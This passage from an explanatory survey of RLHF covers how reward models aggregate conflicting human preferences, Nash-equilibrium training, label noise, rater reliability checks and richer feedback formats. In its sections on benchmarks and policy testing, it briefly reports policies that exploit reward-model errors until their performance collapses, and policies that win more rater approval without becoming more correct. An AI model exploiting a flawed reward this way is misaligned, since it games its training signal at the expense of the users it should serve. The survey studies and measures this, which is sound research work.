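Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works so well if it follows a rule that can override the majority. They point out that developers usually pay for only one label per pair. If every pair of samples for a prompt has exactly one label, and one sample wins all its comparisons, the fitted reward ranks that sample first. If the labels also contain no cycles, the reward reproduces the full ranking they form.

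This is consistent with the Borda result. With one label per pair, every recorded win rate is 0% or 100%, so ordering samples by average win rate is the same as ordering them by number of wins, and a sample that wins every comparison must come first.

But when each pair gets only one label, that label may not match the population's majority preference. In the opening example, suppose a different randomly chosen rater labels each of the three pairs. A wins both of its comparisons only 36% of the time, B wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the remaining 24%. So A, the population's majority choice, is less likely to come first than B, although the theorem holds in every case. If one rater ranks all three samples, as OpenAI's raters did, A comes first 60% of the time, and the result for that prompt reflects one person's opinion.

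A trained reward model also learns from many prompts at once. If its training data includes similar choices labelled by other people, it will probably average over their disagreements, which brings back something like the Borda count. The proof by Xiao and colleagues avoids this by letting every sample have its own score. According to *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Micha, 2025), when the reward has to be a weighted sum of features, Bradley–Terry fitting can rank the sample that every rater prefers below the alternative.

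So the two sets of results are compatible, and the one-label theorem seems a weak explanation for RLHF's success. Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majorities "largely incidental", a by-product of the cost of labels. For developers who can afford several labels per pair, they propose taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward. The scores then follow the Copeland rule, which orders samples by how many rivals they beat. In the opening example, A beats two rivals, B beats one and C beats none.

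This guarantees that a sample with a majority over every rival comes first, so it suits designers who want majority rule. But it treats a 51% majority like a unanimous one and ignores how much each person has at stake, so it would choose A even in the first case above, where B was worth much more to people on average.

### When there is no majority winner

Majority preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose a third of raters rank three samples A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, even though each rater is consistent. Uneven attention can also produce a cycle, even when all the raters would agree after a careful look.

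Xiao and colleagues cite a result that, with only three raters, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of samples grows. This result must rest on an assumption about how much the raters' rankings vary, because three raters with the same ranking never produce a cycle.

For this symmetrical cycle, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three samples the same score. A small imbalance can then change the policy completely. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) describe three types of rater, each with a firm preference on one pair and none on the other two. Suppose 30% prefer B to A, 35% prefer A to C and 35% prefer C to B. The reward model gives A the highest score, and a policy with no limit on how far it could move from its starting model would produce only A. If the first group grew to 37% and the others shrank equally, the policy would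 produce only B.

An alternative to maximising a score is to treat the comparison as a zero-sum game. Two players each choose a sample, and the one whose sample the rater prefers wins a point from the other. The goal of training is the game's minimax equilibrium, a way of choosing samples that does as well as possible against the strongest opponent. When a single score explains the preferences, the equilibrium is to choose the highest-scoring sample, as in ordinary reward maximisation.

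Rock-paper-scissors has the same kind of cycle. A player who chooses rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each, loses on average to an opponent who always plays paper. That opponent wins 40% of rounds, loses 30% and ties the rest. Choosing each option a third of the time is the only strategy that no opponent can beat on average.

When the majorities in a three-way cycle differ in size, the equilibrium policy produces each sample in proportion to the margin of victory between the other two. In the example from Munos and colleagues, it produces A and B 35% of the time each and C 30%. After the population changes, the shares shift only a little, to about 32%, 32% and 37%, whereas the reward-trained policy would have switched completely.

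### From games to training

The game seems to require two policies, but one is enough because both players face the same choices. The policy produces two samples, a rater compares them, and training makes the winner more likely. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proved that this kind of self-play approaches the equilibrium. In its simplest form, each step sets

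new probability of a sample ∝ old probability × exp(η × its win rate against the current policy)

where η controls the size of the step.

In rock-paper-scissors, paper wins most often against a policy that favours rock, so training moves the policy towards paper, then scissors, then rock again. The policy at any moment may be far from the equilibrium, but its average over training gets close. A developer would have to keep many old versions of a language model to use that average.

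Munos and colleagues damp this circling with an algorithm called Nash-MD, in which the policy competes against a blend of itself and the starting model. They proved that the latest policy converges to the equilibrium of a game that includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

They also replace the reward model with a preference model, which reads two answers together and predicts which one a person would choose. It can represent cycles because it doesn't have to give each answer a single score. With enough data, its predictions also don't depend on how often each pair appeared in training, unlike the reward model's scores in the earlier table for options B and R. The drawback is that training has to generate and compare at least two answers to each prompt.

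Swamy and colleagues tested self-play on small artificial choice problems and simulated robots. With three options in a cycle, self-play found the equilibrium almost exactly, while training with a reward model usually settled on one option. They also trained a four-legged robot on a cyclic preference over directions, in which a run loses to one that ends an eighth of a turn ahead of it. During training, the endpoints of its runs traced out a circle.

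When some of the labels were randomly flipped, self-play did about as well as the reward model on some tasks and noticeably worse on others, probably because fitting a reward model averages out some of the noise. In the experiments, a rater was available to compare new samples throughout training, and no language models were tested.

Munos and colleagues trained language models to summarise text and had Google's PaLM 2 judge the results. It chose summaries from the best version of Nash-MD over those from ordinary RLHF 59.8% of the time. Plain self-play won only 48.9% of its comparisons with RLHF. Munos and colleagues say the experiment doesn't show that either approach is superior, because the reward model and the preference model may have differed in quality. It also doesn't show that cycles explain the difference. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extended Nash methods to diffusion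 models, which generate images.

### Is an equilibrium any good?

The equilibrium policy's guarantee of winning at least half of its comparisons also holds against the permitted policy with the highest average value. Gölz and colleagues derive their bound on distortion from this, by showing that a win rate of at least one half implies

0 ≤ (average value of the equilibrium policy) ÷ 4 − ℓ × (highest average value)

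where ℓ = [σ(k) − 1/2] ÷ k. At k = 5, ℓ is about 0.099, so the highest average value is at most 2.5 times that of the equilibrium policy.

The guarantee weakens as people's choices become more reliable, because error-free choices show which sample someone prefers but not by how much. If raters never err, there is no bound. In the opening example, the equilibrium policy always produces A, because A has a majority over both rivals, even though 40% rank A last. In the first of the two cases, this gives an average value of 0.60 when 0.94 was possible. A Nash policy mixes samples when majorities form a cycle, but when one sample beats all the others, it produces only that sample, whatever minorities prefer.

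The equilibrium also depends on the raters' judgments, so if they reward confident errors, the policy that wins comparisons will make those errors. When preferences really do run in a cycle, the equilibrium policy picks among the responses at random. That may be acceptable for a joke or a poem, but it is harder to accept for political questions or medical advice, where two people could ask the same thing and get opposing answers.

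Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested what happens to subgroups. They simulated one comparison per person from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, and set some ratings aside to measure how satisfied people would be. For each of six overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise, they divided the value of the best single mix of coffees for that group by the value the group received.

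In the worst-served group, this ratio averaged 1.28 with a Nash method, compared with 1.12 for serving all four coffees equally often without any training. Nash training raised average satisfaction across the population but lowered it for several groups. An algorithm that was given each person's group memberships, and could vary the mix accordingly, brought the ratio down to 1.08.

In a similar test with AI-generated ratings of six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", however, Nash training left the worst-served group better off. It lowered the ratio from 1.74 to 1.36, partly because two of the untrained policy's answers were wrong. The group-aware algorithm again did best, at 1.07. Much of the loss in both tests came from giving everyone the same mix, which no rule for combining votes can avoid.

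### State the context first

Some disagreement disappears when the question is more specific. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) note that two raters may agree on as few as 65% of comparisons, and argue that many prompts leave out information that would determine which answer is better. For example, the better reply to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor. They propose first choosing a context, such as a description of the user or a criterion for a good answer, and then comparing the answers in that context.

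This divides the possible error into two parts. When there is one correct context, they show that

error in the margin ≤ error when judging in the correct context + change in the predicted margin caused by using the wrong context

If a model judges answers well when given the context, the remaining problem is finding the right context. A developer could then pay people to write down what is missing from a prompt, which might take fewer labels than having them compare many answers.

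Pitis and colleagues tested whether models can use a stated context. They had GPT-4 Turbo generate more than 20,000 examples in which changing the context reverses the preference. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer covers nutrition and history, the other covers economics, and the better choice depends on which topics the context specifies. Without the context, every model they tested scored close to 50%. With a criterion as context, existing models chose correctly between 68% and 93% of the time, and a reward model trained on such examples reached 98.5%.

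The examples were easy by design, and models do not always use the context they receive. When the instructions called for deliberately bad answers, one version of Llama 3 still favoured the normally preferred answer 86.5% of the time on one dataset. The specially trained model did so 29.3% of the time on that dataset, but 51.8% on conversations from Arena.

Finding the context was also hard with real votes. When GPT-4 guessed a context for each Arena conversation from the prompt and the two answers, the specially trained model's accuracy rose only from 77.2% to 78.1%. Accuracy reached 90.9% when GPT-4 could also see which answer the person had preferred, but a developer wouldn't have that information in advance.

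A person's earlier choices may be a better source. Pitis and colleagues created five artificial users and had GPT-4 infer a profile of each from a sample of their preferences. Without a profile, the reward model predicted these users' choices 52.8% of the time. A profile inferred from 32 comparisons raised this to 76.2%, close to the 80.3% the model achieved with the true profile. Real people are probably less consistent than a language model playing a role.

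If the two groups in the opening example differ because one wants a short answer and the other wants detail, stating which the user wants removes the conflict. A single score can represent each group's consistent ranking. But if they disagree about how a chatbot should discuss abortion, describing the groups more precisely won't make them agree, and the designers must decide whether to give each group the answer it prefers or choose one answer for everyone.

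## How can one tell that comparisons have misled a reward model?

Developers usually test a reward model by measuring its held-out accuracy, which is how often it gives the higher score to the answer the rater chose in comparisons set aside before training. This test can detect that a model has memorised its training data or learned too little from it. It can't detect a mistake that raters make consistently, because the test labels contain the same mistake. Suppose a confident tone leads raters to choose the worse answer in 20% of pairs. A reward model that had learned this weakness could reach 100% accuracy, while one that matched the intended reward exactly would reach only 80%.

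Low accuracy is also hard to interpret. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a public reward model whose training data included HH-RLHF. The model disagreed with the raters on 26% of the HH-RLHF pairs it had trained on. The study then used GPT-4 Turbo to label the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the raters on 86% of the pairs where the reward model had agreed with them both before and after training on HH-RLHF, but on only 34% of the pairs where it had disagreed both times. Many of the reward model's apparent errors may therefore be mistakes in the raters' labels, although the two AI models could also be making the same mistakes.

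Testing which features earn reward is more informative. Revel and colleagues fitted the reward model's scores to a list of 19 features and found that being harmless raised an answer's score by 2.09 points, other features being equal. Before the model was trained on HH-RLHF, being harmless had lowered the score by 0.85. They also rewrote answers in a more positive tone, which made the reward model disagree with the raters more often. These tests can expose a bias that somebody already suspects, but they miss any feature that isn't on the list.

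### Flipping labels on purpose

Wu measured how much label error held-out accuracy can hide. Wu swapped the winner and loser in a random share of the 160,800 training comparisons in HH-RLHF, then trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Wu left the test labels unchanged.

Flipping 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 points, and flipping 30% lowered it by 4.5. The average margin shrank much faster, halving when 16% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

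The two measures diverge because random flips pull the votes towards an even split without changing the majority. If raters prefer A to B 95% of the time, flipping 16% of the labels lowers A's share to 81% and the margin from 2.94 to 1.42. A still wins, and accuracy depends only on which sample wins. A smaller margin isn't necessarily harmful. Halving every margin would affect the policy in the same way as doubling β, the strength of the drift penalty, and a developer could compensate by reducing β.

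Errors do more damage when they fall on close pairs. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while flipping the 30% with the largest margins left it largely intact. Real errors probably resemble the first case, since people are least sure when two answers seem about equally good.

Wu then used the reward models for best-of-N sampling on 200 prompts, with up to 64 answers to each, and scored the chosen answers with the model trained on unflipped labels. When half the labels were flipped, choosing the answer that the corrupted model scored highest out of 64 was no better than choosing at random, yet that model's scores for the chosen answers kept rising with N. This would happen even if the scores were meaningless, because the highest of 64 scores is at least as high as the highest of the first 16. For much the same reason, a rising reward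 during training is weak evidence of improvement.

The "gold" judge in this experiment is a reward model fitted to HH-RLHF, so the experiment measures damage relative to the original labels and can't reveal errors already in them. There may be many such errors, since the researchers who built the dataset agreed with its raters only about 63% of the time.

A more sensitive test compared five models trained on corrupted labels with five trained on the original labels, and it detected the corruption even when only 10% of the labels were flipped. But this test requires a reference dataset known to be clean, and a team with enough clean data would train on it instead.

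### Do the log odds add up?

No set of scores could fit the win rates in the earlier example with options B, R and G. A developer can test a dataset for this problem without an outside judge. If each sample has a single score, the log odds for each pair equal the margin, and the margins cancel around any loop:

[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0

Suppose A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time. Each result has log odds of 1.10, so A should beat C with log odds of 2.20, or 90% of the time. If A beats C only 75% of the time, the log odds around the loop sum to 1.10 + 1.10 − 1.10 = 1.10 instead of 0, and no set of scores fits all three results. This test is stricter than a search for preference cycles, which would find none here because A beats both B and C, and B beats C.

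Sampling noise also moves the sum away from zero. With 100 votes on each pair, the sum's standard error is 0.40, so a sum of 1.10 would be hard to attribute to chance. With 20 votes on each pair, the standard error is 0.89, and chance could easily produce the same sum.

In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing applied the test to votes from Arena. Xing removed ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 chatbots. Xing then split the log odds into a part that one score per chatbot can reproduce and a cyclic part that it can't. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total squared log odds. In 2,000 simulated datasets where one score per chatbot was exactly right, noise alone produced an average cyclic share of 2.5%, and a share of 4.2% or more was rare (p = 0.008).

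The evidence that one score is not enough is fairly good, but the misfit is small, about 0.001 bits per vote after correcting for noise. The evidence also depends on how one treats ties, which made up 31% of the original votes. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for both chatbots, the result weakened to p = 0.06, and it was no longer significant once pairs with fewer votes were included.

Xing's theory of limited attention predicts a cyclic part in the votes, but so do other explanations. The votes come from many people and many prompts, and pooling raters who rank the chatbots differently can also produce a cyclic part.

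The test also misses biases that behave like a score, such as a fixed bonus for every answer with a bulleted list, because the bonuses cancel around every loop. Most chatbot answers appear in only one comparison, so a team would have to collect new votes to have any loops to test.

### What response times add

Xing measured what response times reveal by reanalysing an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the bars' true gap in closeness to the target was known. A choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap, while response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest.

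This can help when raters split evenly. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold b for one option or the other. The strength of the preference, v, sets how fast the evidence tends to move. The probability of choosing A is σ(2bv), which is the Bradley–Terry formula, and the average decision time is

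(b ÷ v) × tanh(bv)

or b² if the person is indifferent. Take b = 1. If every rater is indifferent, the votes split evenly and the average time is 1 unit. If half the raters strongly prefer A (v = 2) and half strongly prefer B (v = −2), the votes again split evenly, but the average time is only 0.48 units. The choices look the same in both cases, while the times distinguish a crowd that doesn't care from one that is deeply divided.

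Echenique and colleagues proved that choices and response times together are enough to recover the average strength of preference in a mixed population, even if each anonymous person answers only once. The proof assumes that everyone has the same decision threshold, so a mix of hasty and careful raters would need a more complicated method.

Response times are also hard to compare, because some people are quicker than others and long answers take longer to read. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares times only within groups of similar judgments, such as those from one rater. With simulated response times, it matched ordinary reward learning using 61% to 83% of the data. Its language-model experiment used agreement between raters instead of response times. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) found that response times helped in tests with image preferences,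 but evidence from chatbot answers is scarce because, as Echenique and colleagues note, the standard datasets don't record times.

Response times are also unlikely to reveal a flaw that nobody notices. A rater who never reads a ruinous clause on page nine of a contract will probably take about as long to choose between samples as if the clause weren't there.

### Checking the raters

A team that collects its own comparisons can test how much the labels depend on the way it asked for them.

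| Check | What it detects | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat questions after a few days | Choices that raters don't hold firmly | The same raters, without their earlier answers | Mistakes that raters make every time |
| Swap the positions of the samples | Position bias | A second judgment of some pairs | Biases towards features of the sample, such as length |
| Change the number or identity of the other samples | Context effects and vote splitting | Many judgments of the same samples in different sets | Influences present in every set |
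| Ask experts and give them more time | Visible flaws that ordinary raters overlook | Expertise, and much more time per pair | Facts that the experts can't see either |

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated 75 comparisons with ten people after three days. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They repeated their choice 74% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% of the time when they had called it slightly better. A person who made their usual choice 80% of the time would repeat a choice about 68% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The sample is small, and the answers drew on people's personal information, which may have made them harder to judge than ordinary answers.

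If a rater's answer changes when a question is repeated with the positions swapped, the cause may be position bias or ordinary inconsistency, so a team also needs to repeat some questions in the original order to tell the two apart. AI raters can judge both orders in separate prompts, so no delay is needed between them. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 compared research ideas in both orders, and its verdicts on significance and clarity were the same only 72% to 76% of the time.

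*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) checked for inattentive raters by repeating pairs later in reversed order and by including pairs of identical answers. Its raters judged how similar two answers were, not which was better. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.61 for similarity of form but 0.33 for similarity of meaning. High agreement may therefore partly reflect how easy a feature is to see.

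The two-group test for context effects described earlier needs about 480 usable judgments from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift as large as the one in the medicine example, from 46% to 55%, at the usual 5% significance level.

A related check, which needs no new raters, is to retrain the reward model giving more weight to some kinds of pairs. If this changes how the model ranks samples even when there is plenty of data, the reward depends partly on which pairs were selected.

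To check comparisons against careful judgment, a team could start from the method in Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* They scored HH-RLHF with eight highly ranked reward models and found that on about 26% of pairs, three or fewer of the eight agreed with the rater. Three annotators then relabelled 160 pairs and explained their choices, and they could call both answers good or both bad.

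Of the labels that these annotators overruled and none of the eight reward models had supported, 64% were plain mistakes. In one case, a user asked for date ideas besides board games, and the original rater chose an answer that suggested board games. But only 40 of the relabelled pairs had labels that no model supported. Reward models can also share the raters' biases, so a team should send experts some randomly chosen pairs as well as the disputed ones.

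Agreement between raters is the most commonly reported sign of reliability, but the agreement rate depends heavily on how one counts ties. In *TaP* (2025), three doctoral students labelled 300 pairs and agreed nearly 80% of the time. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, people gave the same verdict 44% of the time and preferred opposite ideas 10% of the time; in the remaining cases, one person called a tie.

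Averages over many raters can be very stable. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split the data in half at random, and found a reliability of about 0.97 for overall preferences. So a new sample of similar raters would probably give similar results. But if all the raters favour a confident tone, that preference will appear in both halves.

### Do benchmark scores predict the trained policy?

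A benchmark avoids some of these problems if its labels don't depend on the raters who supplied the training data. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, and for most a reward model must pick the one good answer out of four. Programs checked some of the answers, for instance to see whether they avoided the letter "u" as instructed, and people verified all the mathematics.

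Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with performance when the reward model picked the best of 16 answers. The score predicted the results of training much less well. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models using PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Very low scores somewhat predicted a poor policy, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced poor policies because they were built from a different language model than the policy.

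Best-of-N sampling is an easier test of a reward model than training a policy on it, because best-of-N only chooses among answers the starting policy already gives. Training can move the policy towards answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. Fang and colleagues compared three reward models that did about equally well in best-of-N sampling. During PPO training, the policies trained on two of them soon got worse as they exploited errors in the reward.

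Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, found a similar result with two reward models that write out their reasoning. The models' accuracy differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. Reward rose steadily when a policy was trained with either model, but one policy improved while the other's performance collapsed.

Lai and colleagues suspected that the second reward model often reached the right verdict for the wrong reason, such as choosing a sympathetic answer because it used bullet points. They had Gemini 3 Pro compare each explanation with a reference. On one benchmark, 59% of the second model's correct verdicts came with a faulty explanation, compared with 40% for the first.

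A reward model's accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the trained policy, depending on the benchmark. A score that also required a sound explanation correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. This check is promising, but the correlations come from a handful of reward models, some of which Lai and colleagues had trained to give better explanations. Two other limitations are that Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and that the reason a model gives may not be what determined its verdict.

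The best benchmark may depend on the intended use. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can judge answers for particular users, and reports that its scores correlate with the results of best-of-N sampling and PPO better than other benchmarks' scores do.

### Testing the policy itself

A team can get some warning of what a new reward model will do before training on it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, suggest drawing about 16 answers per prompt from the current policy and scoring them with the old and new reward models. For any feature, such as length, the forecast is

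change in the feature ≈ κ × average over prompts of Cov(feature, new score − old score)

where κ is a positive constant that depends on the training setup. Suppose half the answers to a prompt contain a list, and the new model scores those 0.5 higher than the old one did but leaves the others unchanged. The covariance is 0.125, so the policy should produce more lists.

Wang and colleagues tested this on reward models they had altered to favour or penalise particular features. They correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which the forecast was the same from every starting policy, and their forecasts explained 82% of the variation in formatting and length after 200 training steps. The forecast predicts how training will change the policy but doesn't measure whether the change is an improvement.

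Short training runs can also mislead. Wang and colleagues ranked six altered reward models by how far each one's reward exceeded the scores of two stronger reward models. After 20 to 30 steps, the ranking closely matched their forecast, but by steps 160 to 200 it had largely reversed. The order held for three ordinary upgrades to better reward models. A team that changes what its reward model favours should therefore train for as long as it plans to in practice before judging the result.

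The most direct test is to take tasks where the team knows the right answer and have people judge the policy's answers from before and after training, without knowing which is which. The team should count both how often the judges accept a wrong answer and how often the policy is right, because Wen and colleagues found that raters' approval could rise while correctness hardly changed. The team can also look for loopholes by training a second policy from scratch on the finished reward model, as Ibarz and colleagues did. Where nobody knows the right answer, the team has to rely on human or AI judgment again, preferably from judges with more time and information than the original raters.

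## What can be gained by asking raters for more than a choice?

A rater who picks the better of two dangerous answers usually knows that both are dangerous, but the choice doesn't record this. Developers can collect this knowledge by adding a question or by changing the one they ask. Each change relies on a new assumption about how people answer.

### Is the better answer good enough?

Suppose one user asks how to clean a bathroom, and both answers recommend mixing bleach with ammonia, as in the earlier example. Another user asks how to clean a kitchen, and both answers are safe. In each pair, raters prefer the more detailed answer nine times out of ten, so both pairs have a margin of 2.2. We then ask one rater per prompt whether the preferred answer is acceptable.

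| Prompt | Raters preferring the detailed answer | Is it acceptable? | Its score | Score of the other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom | 90% | No | Probably below 0 | 2.2 lower, so also below 0 |
| Kitchen | 90% | Yes | Probably above 0 | 2.2 lower, so uncertain |

To use this label, the designer sets the score r to zero at the border of acceptability and assumes that a rater accepts a sample with probability σ(r). One label shows which side of the border a sample is probably on, but not how far away it is. If 20% of raters accepted the bathroom answer, its best-fitting score would be ln(0.2/0.8), about −1.39. If everyone rejected it, that score would fall without limit, just as margins grow without limit when comparisons are unanimous.

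Rho and Lee collect the same information by adding an option to reject every sample shown:

P(A chosen) = exp(r(A)) / [1 + sum of exp(r) over the samples shown]

The 1 stands for rejection, which has a score of zero. The method draws answers in small batches and stops once the fitted reward indicates that one is good enough. On film-review text, it let through 70% fewer unacceptable outputs than ordinary best-of-N when tuned for reliability, and ran over 22% faster when tuned for speed.

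The formula assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), so near-copies can distort the zero point. If half of raters accept an answer shown alone, its score is 0. If they see it alongside an identical copy, each copy gets 25% of the choices and 50% of raters still reject both. Each copy then scores ln(0.25/0.5), about −0.69, although raters like the answer as much as before. Using a separate question to ask whether the preferred sample is acceptable avoids this.

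Designers also have to keep the share of rejections in the data unchanged. If raters reject everything in 20% of questions and the designer duplicates those cases until they make up half the data, every score drops by ln 4, about 1.39.

Labeling samples as positive or negative helps only if the border between the two labels separates some samples from others. *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (2026) constructs a case in which every sample gets a positive label, so the labels add no information, while comparisons still locate the unknown quantity quickly.

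### Ratings alongside comparisons

Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, combine ratings and comparisons in a model called SCoRa. It treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item whose score, t, the model learns from the data. With yes-or-no ratings, and up to a choice of units, the two kinds of answer follow

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

P(A rated favourably) = σ(r(A) − t)

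The same scores explain both, and t serves as the zero point. SCoRa also handles finer scales. It uses the same threshold for every sample, whereas Rho and Lee let the standard vary with the prompt, since people may demand more of a factual answer than of a poem. A shared threshold makes scores from different prompts comparable, but only if raters judge samples by the same standard on every prompt.

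In simulations with 100 items, comparisons alone did slightly better than a mixture of comparisons and ratings when the two cost the same and the simulation chose items at random. The mixture did better when a comparison cost three or eight times as much as a rating, accuracy mattered most for the best items, and the ratings came first so that comparisons could concentrate on items that already looked good. In one such test, the estimated scores had a weighted correlation with the true scores of about 0.6 when the whole budget went to either ratings or comparisons, and around 0.9 when each got at least a tenth of the budget.

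The explanation is plausible, because cheap ratings can find the good items and comparisons can then rank them. But the test used simulated raters that followed the model, and its budget was large enough for 1,000 ratings of every item, whereas a chatbot answer rarely gets more than one judgment.

Real raters also use scales differently. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, models each person's rating as

rating = slope × reward + offset + noise

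A generous rater has a high offset, and one who uses the whole scale has a steep slope. Estimates from a few ratings are unreliable, so Raj moves each person's slope and offset towards the average. The person's own estimate gets the weight

variance between raters ÷ (variance between raters + sampling variance of this rater's estimate)

For 1,394 people in the PRISM dataset, this correction lowered the typical error in predicting a rating from 25.5 to 23.3 points out of 100. Most of the gain came from correcting offsets, and that part remained even when Raj shuffled the reward scores. The correction needs several ratings from each identifiable person. If the slope is positive, it also can't change how the reward model orders samples for any one person, so it helps with thresholds and sizes but not with rankings.

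Ratings can also guide which pairs to train on, though the evidence conflicts. *AIR* (2025) found that training on pairs of highly rated answers produced better models than training on pairs of poorly rated answers with the same gap in score. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) found that absolute quality mattered much less than the gap. But it tested the effect of quality on pairs whose two answers had identical scores, which probably left little to learn at any level of quality.

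Because ratings are expensive, *PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to score single answers using only pairwise data. This reduces the labeling needed, but pairwise data still don't determine which score should count as zero.

### Ties and strength of preference

A tie option lets raters report that they see no difference. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, use a model by Rao and Kupper, in which

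P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + θ × exp(r(B))]

Swapping A and B in the formula gives the probability that B wins, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. At θ = 1 there are no ties, and this is the Bradley–Terry model. With a larger θ, raters need a bigger difference between A and B before they choose one.

Suppose that of 16 raters, six prefer A, one prefers B and nine call it a tie. The margin depends on how the designer treats the ties.

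| Treatment of ties | Margin of A over B |
|---|---|
| Half a win for each sample | 0.65 |
| Rao–Kupper model, with θ = 5 | 1.10 |
| Ties dropped | 1.79 |

*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes the first treatment as an earlier practice in chatbot rankings. Forcing raters to choose has the same effect on average if they pick at random when they see no difference. Liu and colleagues proved that, under the Rao–Kupper model, forced choices always shrink the margin but preserve the order.

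A second tie model, by Davidson, supports the third row. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains that this model keeps the ratio of wins to losses the same as in the Bradley–Terry model. The six-to-one votes then imply a margin of ln 6, and dropping the ties doesn't change that estimate. Both models can fit the votes on a single pair perfectly, so choosing between them requires votes on many pairs with different margins.

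Liu and colleagues tested their approach with ties labelled by AI models. Of more than 160,000 pairs in HH-RLHF, one language model marked 847 as ties and another marked 3,553. Training with the tie model helped mainly when tied pairs made up a large share of the data. A tie can mean that both answers are excellent, that both are bad, or that the rater couldn't tell. A separate "both bad" button at least removes the second meaning. HelpSteer2-Preference had such an option, but according to Rho and Lee, its developers used it only to discard pairs.

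Strength labels record how much better raters think one answer is than another, which a choice alone doesn't show. In the earlier example, correcting a spelling mistake earned a margin of 4.60, while the better advice about a risky operation, which 60% of raters preferred, earned only 0.41. With strength labels, raters might call the spelling correction "negligibly better" and the advice "significantly better".

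Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe a common way of using such labels, which Meta tried for its Llama 2 models. It changes the loss to

loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser) − m)

where m runs from 0 for "negligibly better" to 3 for "significantly better". The spelling margin stays at 4.60. If raters on both sides of the medical question consider their preferred advice significantly better, its margin rises to 2.32. The spelling mistake now counts for twice as much as the advice, down from eleven times. But a margin of 2.32 would mean that 91% of raters prefer the advice, when only 60% do. The fixed numbers mix how much people care with how far they agree.

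Afsharrad and colleagues replace the fixed numbers with cut points along the margin, which they learn together with the reward. As the margin grows, the most likely label shifts from "slightly better" to "significantly better". On 448 held-out pairs, the model predicted the strength label to within one step on a seven-step scale 72.5% of the time. The best fixed-number method reached 48.7%, even with cut points fitted afterwards.

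The effect on ordinary accuracy was less consistent. The main version of the method had a higher average score than all three fixed-number methods in seven of 12 combinations of training data, starting model and benchmark. Raters may also mean different things by "significantly better", but the method learns one set of cut points for all of them.

The share of raters who agree is another possible measure of preference strength. Kaufmann and colleagues used it as the target probability in the Bradley–Terry loss and found no improvement on RewardBench 2.

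### Comparing answers to different prompts

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) notes that scores fitted within each prompt may not share a common scale, and that comparing answers to different prompts can supply one. If the scores for one prompt give no information about the scores for another, putting 1,000 prompts on the same scale takes at least 999 such comparisons.

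Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, collected these judgments from people and from ChatGPT. In one example, raters preferred a suggestion to bathe an itchy dog to a refusal to give a chili recipe, though each had lost to a better answer to the same request. When both answers had won their original comparisons, or both had lost, raters still had a preference 71% of the time. When one had won and the other had lost, raters preferred the earlier loser 19% of the time and called a tie 28% of the time. So winning a comparison is a poor guide to an answer's absolute quality.

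Their training method, Joint Preference Optimization (JPO), extends direct preference optimization (DPO) to such pairs. Its score for a sample is

β × log(joint probability of prompt and answer under the policy ÷ their joint probability under the starting model)

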